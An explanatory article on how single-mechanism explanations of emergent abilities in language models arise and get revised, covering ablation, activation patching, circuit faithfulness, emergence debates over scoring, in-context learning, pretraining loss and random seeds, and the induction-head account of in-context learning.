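# How single-mechanism explanations of emergent abilities rise and get revised

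## What it means to credit an ability to one mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour through the internal parts and computations that produce it. A language model, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns its abilities through a training process that developers design. They do not write the abilities in, so nobody knows in advance how a given model will translate a sentence or add two numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes working out how a network does such things as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it.

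Some of the field's best-known findings are single-mechanism explanations, which attribute all or most of a broad ability to one kind of component or algorithm. In in-context learning, for example, a model uses material in its prompt to do better on what follows. Researchers have credited this ability to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. They have also attributed factual recall to memory stores in a model's middle layers, and addition to one algorithm that treats numbers as positions on a circle. Later work revised all three explanations.

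### How a transformer predicts the next word

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what it computes, to lower the next-token loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 1.39 for a probability of one quarter, about 0.69 for one half, and zero for a probability of one.

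Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that appears in much of this research, has 12 layers. Each layer has two parts, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail.

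The first part is a set of attention heads (12 per layer in GPT-2 small), which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. No other component moves information between positions. Each head compares a "query" computed at the current position with a "key" computed at that position and every earlier one, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then collects information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result at the current position.

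The second part is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token position separately. Its units, called neurons, each respond to some pattern in the vector at that position. Each neuron then adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of its response.

Heads and MLPs do not pass their results directly to one another. They read from and add to a shared running sum, the residual stream. If r⁽ⁱ⁾ stands for the stream after layer i, a⁽ⁱ⁾ for the output of that layer's attention heads and m⁽ⁱ⁾ for the output of its MLP, then

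r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score per possible token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The stream is built by addition, and analysts usually hold the rescaling step before the logits fixed, so each logit is a sum of contributions from every head, every MLP and the original token. Researchers can therefore reasonably ask how much a single head contributed to an answer. The sum captures only direct contributions, though. A head in layer 3 also changes the input to layer 7, and researchers have to intervene on the model to measure that effect.

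### Few-shot prompting and the word "emergent"

A few-shot prompt contains a few worked examples followed by a new item. Given "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", a capable model continues with "maison", although the prompt contains no instruction to translate into French and the model's weights have not changed. Few-shot accuracy is the share of new items the model answers correctly after such examples.

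Researchers have used "emergent" in several senses. In the best-known sense, an ability is emergent if small models score no better than chance on it while larger models of the same design score well. The word can also describe an ability that appears abruptly partway through the training of one model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), discusses emergence alongside phase transitions of this kind. More loosely, the word covers anything that training produces without anyone having aimed at it. *The Hydra Effect*, by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), uses it this way to describe a form of self-repair in language models. The first two senses fit naturally with single-mechanism explanations, because a sudden jump in ability suggests that one part has just formed.

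### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means switching off a component to see what the model loses. Researchers can set the component's output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later layers may depend on the usual output level. Many therefore prefer mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes whatever varies between those prompts and keeps whatever they share, so what the ablation removes depends on the choice of prompts.

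Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal states, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one state, such as the output of a single MLP, with the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that MLP carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The result doesn't show whether the MLP also carries the information that the sentence is in English or that the answer is a place, because both prompts share those properties. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead show where the model keeps track of the language.

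Patching can also be done in two directions. Researchers can put a state from a corrupted run into a clean one and see whether the model stops giving the right answer (noising), or put a state from a clean run into a corrupted one and see whether the right answer returns (denoising). The two directions can give different results for the same component.

### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a model's components said to carry out a given task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the name "Mary". They found 26 attention heads that together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They called the heads that do the last step "name movers".

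To check a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how well the remainder performs. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that survives. In the form used by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, among others, it is

F(c) = (score of circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of full model − score with everything ablated)

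If the full model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly, the fully ablated model gets 10% by luck, and the circuit alone gets 74%, then F = (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80. Subtracting 0.10 ensures that a useless circuit, which would also get 10%, scores zero.

A circuit's faithfulness score can exceed 1, which means the circuit produces a larger effect than the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a score of 3.48. Scores above 1 are possible when the ablation removes components that work against the measured answer, such as the two heads Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small that make the model less likely to predict the correct name. The score also depends on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports consistently lower scores for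 the GPT-2 small circuit from ablating the connections outside the circuit instead of the components. Two faithfulness scores are comparable only if they come from the same ablation, prompts and metric.

### Necessary and sufficient

A component is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when everything else is off, and necessary if the behaviour fails without it. Everyday phrases like "this part does the job" tend to blur the distinction, but in a network with spare capacity, a component can be sufficient without being necessary.

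We can compare a model in which either of two routes, A or B, is enough to reach the right answer with a version that needs both.

| Switched off | Accuracy if either route is enough | Accuracy if the model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% |

In the middle column, A and B are each sufficient, because the model still answers everything with the other off, so neither is necessary. A researcher who had found only A would measure a faithfulness of 1 and might well conclude that A is how the model does the task. Another researcher, who ablated A and saw no change, might conclude that A has nothing to do with it. Both conclusions would be wrong, even though the experiments are sound. In the right-hand column, each route is necessary and neither is sufficient.

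The direction of patching affects which routes an experiment finds. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that when either of two routes can produce the answer, corrupting one of them (noising) changes nothing, so noising misses both. Restoring either one (denoising) brings the answer back, so denoising finds both. When the routes work only together, noising finds both and denoising misses both.

GPT-2 small showed this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, they expected performance on the task to collapse, but it fell by only 5% because other heads that had not been doing this job took it over. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues then found the same compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout.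 After they ablated one attention layer, a later one partly made up for it. Heimersheim and Nanda put the recovery in that model at about 70% of the lost contribution. An important component can therefore look minor when ablated, so a small drop in performance is weak evidence that a component is idle.

Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test, called completeness, in which researchers remove the same components from the circuit and the full model, then check whether the two still perform alike. In the two-route example, if the circuit contains only A, removing A leaves it with nothing, while the full model can still use B. The difference in performance shows that the circuit is missing a route. Their own circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance, a good result for faithfulness. It also passed the completeness test when they removed heads at random or by type. But when they searched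 for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, they found gaps between the circuit and the model as large as 87% of the model's original performance.

### The parts of a mechanistic claim

"Component X is responsible for ability Y" leaves a good deal open. A claim that later evidence can test has to answer five questions:

1. Which component or algorithm is it about?
2. Which behaviour does it explain, and how do researchers measure that behaviour?
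3. What share of the behaviour does it explain?
4. In which models does it hold?
5. Is it the only explanation?

Whether an ability rests on "a few" components depends in part on what counts as a component. Heads and neurons are convenient units because the architecture supplies them, but Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that many of them respond to several unrelated things, so they may not be natural parts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to neurons. On tests of subject-verb agreement in a Llama model, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Circuits built from individual neurons were also about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output, which is one step later in the same computation.

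The choice of measure can matter as much. On the sentences about Mary and John, GPT-2 small rates the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, yet gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. In-context learning is also measured in two ways, by few-shot accuracy and by the token-loss difference, which is how much better a model predicts a late token in a text (usually the 500th) than an early one (usually the 50th). A component could matter a great deal for one of these measures and hardly at all for the other.

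Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, so other mechanisms may contribute even when the work is careful. Results can also fail to carry over between models. In a preliminary study of GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but some of those heads did not attend to the names. Even within one model, a patching result covers only the kinds of prompt used in the experiment.

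Uniqueness is the hardest part to establish. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an ablation supports the claim that intervening on a circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts, but does not show that the behaviour comes from that circuit alone. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that repeated searches for the circuit behind a single copying task returned different sets of connections that performed the same function.

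### Four kinds of revision

A revision is a later change to a single-mechanism explanation. Imagine that researchers have credited translation to one type of attention head, H.

Narrowing keeps H as the explanation but limits the claim, for example when H turns out to translate single words but not sentences, or to matter only in small models. Replacement attributes the ability to another mechanism, G, because G produces it and H only tends to be present when G is. Addition keeps H but includes other mechanisms, so that H explains perhaps a third of the ability. Merging combines rival explanations, H and G, that turn out to describe the same components or two stages of one process.

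One explanation can go through several of these in turn, and they can be hard to tell apart. If ablating H doesn't affect a model's translations but ablating G ruins them, that suggests replacement. The same result would appear if H normally contributed to translation but G could compensate for its loss, which would make this a case of addition. To distinguish the two, researchers have to examine what H contributes while the model is intact, or ablate the components in combination.

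## Test scores across model sizes

Researchers first identified emergent abilities from graphs of test scores, without looking inside the models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the term its best-known meaning, an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They also pointed out that extending the trend from smaller models would not predict such an ability.

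"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collected dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters (weights), and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did substantially better. The size at which an ability appeared varied between model families. PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance with 62 billion parameters on 14 tasks where larger versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 had scored near chance.

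Wei and colleagues wrote that they had few compelling explanations for emergent abilities. They suggested, for example, that a task with many reasoning steps might need a model with a minimum number of layers. In 2023, two groups each proposed a single factor to explain most of the listed abilities.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, put the jumps down to the way researchers score answers. Suppose that a model's loss on each token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, with constants c > 0 and α < 0:

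loss(N) = (N/c)^α

The probability of getting one token right is then p = exp(−loss(N)), which also changes smoothly. But a test that gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right will report roughly p^L. (This treats the tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is untrue, though the formula still reproduces the shape of the published curves.) For a ten-token answer:

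| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

The middle column falls steadily, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model with a true score of 0.001 will get nothing right on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, so it appears to lack the ability.

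GPT-3's three-digit addition fits this pattern quite well. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports figures from earlier work showing accuracy of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, those scores correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. That is a gain of roughly 19 percentage points per doubling of model size over the first interval and 13 over the second, so per-digit accuracy did not improve faster during the apparent leap.

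Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the scoring method produces these jumps by having four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. By exact match, scores on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they rescored the same outputs by counting wrong tokens, scores improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

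Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. More than 92% of the reported cases came from two scoring methods: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the right option gets the highest probability and none otherwise. They could not re-score most of those cases because the models' outputs were not public, so the 92% figure is not the share of emergent abilities that better scoring would remove, though it is sometimes read that way. For LaMDA, whose outputs were available, they switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

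Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in models whose scores were still at chance. But they considered the explanation incomplete because it doesn't show why the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning also become better than chance, or at what model size a score will start to rise sharply. Berti and colleagues report that on a few tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, scores jump even when the scoring gives partial credit.

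They also object to counting wrong tokens in arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. This is a fair complaint about the measure as a test of arithmetic skill, but it does not fix the problem with exact match, which would still show a jump if digit accuracy rose smoothly.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) provides a more direct counterexample, an artificial retrieval task that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve. This threshold comes from the model, not the scoring. The metric explanation therefore holds for much of the arithmetic evidence but not for every jump. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, still presents the suddenness of emergence as contested.

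### In-context learning as the common factor

Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed a different explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* Most evidence for emergence came from models that had worked examples in the prompt or had been through instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. They suggested that large models might have become better at a single skill, working out a task from examples, rather than acquiring dozens of separate abilities.

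To test this, Lu and colleagues separated the effects of few-shot prompting, instruction tuning and prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. Berti and colleagues report that the tests covered four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) and 22 tasks. In the key control, base models, which have no instruction tuning, answered without examples in the prompt. They did only marginally better than guessing on all but two tasks: Hindu Knowledge, which depends on memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests formal knowledge of language. Lu and colleagues concluded that emergent abilities that require reasoning depend on in-context learning.

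The experiment shows that these models needed examples, which is a weaker claim than the "just" in the title implies. A model can use examples to work out what the question is and what form the answer should take, so a base model might fail without them even if it could do the underlying task. Small models also fail when given the same examples. Either in-context learning improves with size, in which case its emergence needs explaining, or something else improves with size.

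Instruction-tuned models pose a further problem because they can answer without any examples. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families. They compared each tuned model's scores without examples to its base model's scores with examples. The tasks included three that earlier researchers had labelled emergent and three that they had not. The two sets of scores correlated significantly, and the team concluded that instruction tuning leaves a model with much the same limits as its base version. This fits Lu and colleagues' account, but two models with the same pretraining would probably do badly on the same tasks even if they solved tasks in different ways.

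Berti and colleagues doubt that the 2023 result applies to newer systems. OpenAI's o3, for example, answered 87.7% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly. Models like o3 have had extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which Lu and colleagues' models lacked. The newer models' success therefore restricts the claim to the base and instruction-tuned models of that period, but does not contradict the original experiment.

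### Thresholds in pretraining loss

A small model trained on a lot of text can outperform a larger one trained on little. Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore compared models by their pretraining loss, the average next-token loss on the training text, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained three models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens, along with 28 smaller ones, keeping the data, tokenization and architecture the same. They tested the models on 12 English and Chinese datasets.

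Models of different sizes with the same loss got nearly the same scores. On eight datasets, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam set, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems), every model scored at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

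The older definition then follows from the new one. With a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with size as L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size would remove and N₀ and α are positive constants. If an ability appears when the loss drops below η, the smallest model that has it contains

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. A smooth fall in loss thus produces a sharp threshold in size.

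These jumps remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with continuous measures, and their analysis of the Brier score shows a weakness in the argument from LaMDA. On a four-option question, a model that gives every option 25% scores (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, where lower is better. A model that starts out guessing confidently scores worse, and it can improve smoothly to 0.75 by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. Du and colleagues saw the Brier score improve before the threshold, but only within the range of random guessing. A smooth Brier curve can therefore hide the point at which a model starts to do better than random guessing.

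Berti and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues (2025) that may explain why an ability appears only at a particular loss. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a critical share of biographies, models memorized almost none of them, even after thousands of exposures to each fact. They propose that a model has limited capacity and uses it wherever it reduces the loss most, so the biographies become worth learning only at a definite point. This transition, too, appeared in a continuous measure, the loss on held-out text.

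Later tests give the loss account mixed support. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), transformers of several sizes learned one part of an artificial recall task at a loss of around 0.065 and another at a little over 0.1. These losses were close across sizes, except for the smallest model in one comparison. Loss predicted when each ability would appear in this task, but the threshold differed between abilities.

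The clearest evidence against the account is a study by Elhady and colleagues (2025), which Berti and colleagues summarize. Elhady and colleagues took Llama 2, which had been trained mostly on English, and continued training it on text in Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. Some runs used only the new language and others included 20% English. Both versions predicted text in the new language equally well, yet their accuracy on multiple-choice tests differed by as much as seven points. In Basque, the version with English gained eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the version without it did not improve. The runs without English had lost nearly all their in-context learning within the first 2,000 steps. Two models can therefore have the same loss but different abilities if their training data differ. Du and colleagues had deliberately held the training data constant. The result also gives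 some support to Lu and colleagues, since the version that lost its in-context learning did not improve.

Interest in loss as a guide to ability has nevertheless grown. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a common measure for comparing developers' models. The post gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's losses have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, so they are not comparable with Du and colleagues' 2.2. The models also differed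 in much besides loss, so the figures cannot show that reaching 0.76 made the mathematics possible.

### Variation between random seeds

Most scaling graphs show one training run per model size. Each run starts from random weights and sees its data in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked how much of a jump in scores might be due to chance.

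Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. If that share is 20%, 50% and 80% at three successive sizes, the average over many runs climbs smoothly, but a researcher who trains one model per size may well see a failure followed by a success and report a sudden jump. With other seeds, the same task can produce a smooth curve.

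The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. This counts against Schaeffer and colleagues' view that continuous scoring should smooth out the jumps. The results also complicate the idea of a fixed threshold. There was a minimum size for success (three layers in one series of models), but most runs failed until the models were considerably larger.

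Pretraining hundreds of large models would cost too much, so for a more realistic test Zhao and colleagues took the existing Qwen2.5 language models, randomized the last attention layer and output stage, and continued training with 80 different seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the new data, runs of the half-billion-parameter model again split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it didn't answer in multiple-choice form, and the other scored at least 25%, which is chance level. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably reached at least chance. Much of this split reflects whether the model learned the test's format, and it is unknown whether full-scale pretraining runs would split the same way.

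Test scores look smoother in large surveys of finished models. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. We would expect the same result if individual models improved suddenly but at different sizes, because pooling them would blur the jumps.

### Different mechanisms behind the same curve

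Models can get the same score by following different rules, as another experiment by Zhao and colleagues illustrates. They trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model can learn the correct rule, which is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or it can learn to move the first auxiliary verb. The two rules give the same answer on every question in the training data and differ only on sentences such as "The unicorn that can sing does move", where the second rule would wrongly begin the question with "can". On these test sentences, most of the six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. On questions like those in training, the two groups would have had the same scores and the same curves.

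Changing the test exposed the difference here because the researchers already knew which two rules to look for. For most abilities, nobody knows the possible rules in advance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking any claimed jump with a continuous score, with different prompts and without worked examples, and looking for an internal measure that changes before the score does. Krakauer and colleagues (2025), whose argument Berti and colleagues adopt, go further, arguing that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can establish emergence without an identified internal mechanism.

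Lu and colleagues' explanation has the same gap, because in-context learning is itself a behavior that needs explaining. Adding or removing examples from a prompt cannot identify which components of the model produce it. The first influential proposal, induction heads, came from observing models during training.

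## Timing in training: induction heads and in-context learning

The case that induction heads explain in-context learning began with their timing in training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic saved copies of 34 transformers at intervals during training and found that induction heads and in-context learning appeared at about the same point. They proposed that these heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models, but called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

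### The two-head circuit

The same group had found induction heads the year before, in models with two layers and no MLPs. The circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. One of the team's example texts was the opening of *Harry Potter*, which mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches another "Mrs". If we treat each name as a single token, the circuit works like this:

1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" at the position of "Dursley" attends one place back and copies information about "Mrs" into the vector there. That vector now records both the current token and the one before it.
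2. In a later layer, at the second "Mrs", the induction head's query matches keys that record "Mrs" as the preceding token. Its attention therefore goes to "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit for "Dursley" as the next token.

The same steps work for any two tokens, even a pair that never occurred together in training. They require two layers because a head computes its attention to a position from the vectors at that position and the current one. In the first layer, the vector for "Dursley" contains nothing about the preceding word.

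This circuit is hard to read from the weights of a large model, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads as heads that do both prefix matching and copying on random tokens, where grammar and general knowledge are no help. To test for prefix matching, they repeated a string of 25 random tokens four times and measured how much attention a head gave to the tokens that had followed the current one in earlier repeats. To test for copying, they measured how much a head raised the logits of the tokens it attended to, compared with other tokens.

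Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked the description in a comment published with the paper. He replaced the heads' attention in a two-layer model with idealized rules. Making the previous-token head always attend one place back avoided 99% of the increase in loss that ablating the head would cause. For the induction head, a simple matching rule avoided about 65% of the increase, and allowing for two-token matches added another 10%. The textbook account of the circuit therefore describes most, but not all, of what an induction head does.

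### Which kind of in-context learning

The GPT-3 paper had measured in-context learning by few-shot accuracy, while Kaplan and colleagues' research on scaling laws had looked at how loss falls over the course of a text. Olsson and colleagues chose the second approach because it covers all kinds of text and does not depend on which tasks a researcher picks, though they acknowledged that it does not isolate specific behaviours.

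"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much lower the model's loss is on the 500th token than on the 50th. These positions were chosen somewhat arbitrarily, but other choices gave similar results. A difference of 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

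### A jump early in training

The 34 models included small ones with one to six layers, some without MLPs, and a full-scale series of 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference was below 0.15 nats early in training. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and then stayed level. More than 75% of the final difference formed in this window, when induction heads also appeared. One-layer models never formed induction heads or developed much in-context learning.

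The change also appeared as a bump in the overall training loss. This is unusual because that loss averages over so many kinds of prediction that most single abilities have no visible effect on it. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the training settings that seemed to explain the bump. In the small models, however, the bump came at 1 to 3 billion tokens, which overlaps with the period when the learning rate was still rising, up to 1.5 billion tokens.

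Predictions of individual words were more specific evidence of copying. During the jump, models became better at predicting the last piece of "Dursleys", a name that had already occurred several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they now gave too much probability to another "Mrs Dursley". Copying would cause that mistake, but a general improvement in prediction would not. Olsson and colleagues offered this single passage as an illustration.

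### Smeared keys

To go beyond observation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. In these "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key of a token with the key of the token before it. At position j, the new key is

σ(α) × kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) × kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of α during training, and the function σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. When that number is 1, the head works normally. When it is 0, the key at "Dursley" is the key of "Mrs", so a query for "Mrs" makes the head attend to "Dursley" without a previous-token head.

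If induction heads cause the jump, one-layer models with smeared keys should now show it, and deeper models might show it sooner. If they are only one of several causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results fitted the first prediction. One-layer models developed in-context learning for the first time, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

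This is stronger evidence than the original coincidence in timing because the researchers changed when induction heads could form, and the timing of in-context learning changed too. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large gain in in-context learning. But the team trained smeared-key models with only one or two layers, and larger models could also have other mechanisms.

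### Ablations in the small models

The team also ablated individual heads in the small models, more than 50,000 times across many points in training. They ran the model once to record where every head attended, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the other heads forced to attend to the same places as before. This measures the effect of a head's output, except for its influence on where later heads attend. When a previous-token head is ablated this way, the induction head still attends to "Dursley", so the method attributes most of the circuit's effect to the induction head.

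From the start of the jump to the end of training, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference in small models without MLPs. The result is convincing for these models because, apart from a rescaling step, their logits are a sum of the heads' outputs and a term that depends only on the current token, so any use of earlier text must come from the heads. In models with MLPs, a head's effect also depends on how later MLPs process its output, and Olsson and colleagues considered the ablations in those models only suggestive. They did not ablate heads in the full-scale models, where doing so would have taken much more compute.

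The ablations also showed that a larger token-loss difference does not always mean a better model. Removing most of the other heads increased the difference. Olsson and colleagues think this happens because a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context.

### From copying to more abstract patterns

Repeating a name is much simpler than translating a sentence from examples. To connect the two, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in large models also match tokens more loosely. A head might find an earlier token that is similar to the current one rather than identical, such as the same word in another language, and promote a counterpart of the token that followed it.

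They found examples in their 13-billion-parameter model. One induction head attended to the corresponding words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number labels the combination of a month or colour with an animal or fruit. At the colon, it gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. Both heads also passed the tests on random tokens, although the translation head had a copying score of only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied literally. The team selected these heads as illustrations, so the examples show that induction heads can do more than copy, but they don't establish how much in-context learning such heads account for.

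D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, later gave a mathematical account of one form of loose matching. They trained small transformers on sequences in which each token depends on the k tokens before it. The circuit weights evidence from every earlier position by e^(sum of β over matching tokens), with a learned β for each of the k places. If k is 2 and both values of β are 2, an earlier position that matches both tokens gets a weight of about 55, a match on one gets 7.4, and no match gets 1. This lets the model use partial matches when exact ones are rare. But the circuit compares whole tokens, so this does not explain how a head could match words by meaning.

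The last two of the team's six arguments were inferences. In a two-layer model without MLPs, they could work out from the weights how induction heads operate, and they saw no other plausible source of in-context learning. Large and small models also went through similar jumps, which suggested that the same mechanism caused them. They conceded that a larger model has more heads, which leaves room for mechanisms that a small one lacks.

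### How the team graded its evidence

Olsson and colleagues graded the evidence separately for two claims, that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and that they account for most of it:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
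| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The best-known version of the hypothesis is in the bottom right cell. Even its "medium" rating looks a little generous, because the team rated the smeared-key evidence weak for large models and judged that the example heads showed only that the hypothesis is plausible. The main remaining evidence is the coincidence in timing.

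### What a coincidence in time can support

The timing was imprecise for large models because the team had only about 15 snapshots of each, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next. In models with a constant batch size, the snapshots around the jump came at about 2.2, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. Two changes could have happened more than a billion tokens apart and still have appeared simultaneous.

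More precise timing would not rule out a shared cause, a possibility Olsson and colleagues raised themselves. The jump may occur when a model learns to compose layers, so that a later head can use what an earlier one has written. Induction heads would form then, but so would any other mechanism that depends on composition. The smeared-key experiment partly weakens this objection, because a one-layer model cannot compose layers but still developed in-context learning once induction heads could form. In a 40-layer model, though, several mechanisms could still have appeared together.

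The 75% figure is the share of the token-loss difference that formed during a certain period. It does not measure how much induction heads contribute, because it would be the same whether they produced all of that gain or a tenth of it. Timing is more useful for ruling out explanations. For example, induction heads could not have caused in-context learning if it had appeared well before them.

The mechanism may also change after the jump. The token-loss difference stays at about 0.4 nats, but the model's predictions at the 50th token keep improving, and the same further gain is probably harder to achieve from a better starting point. Olsson and colleagues were therefore more confident in their explanation for the time of the jump than for the end of training.

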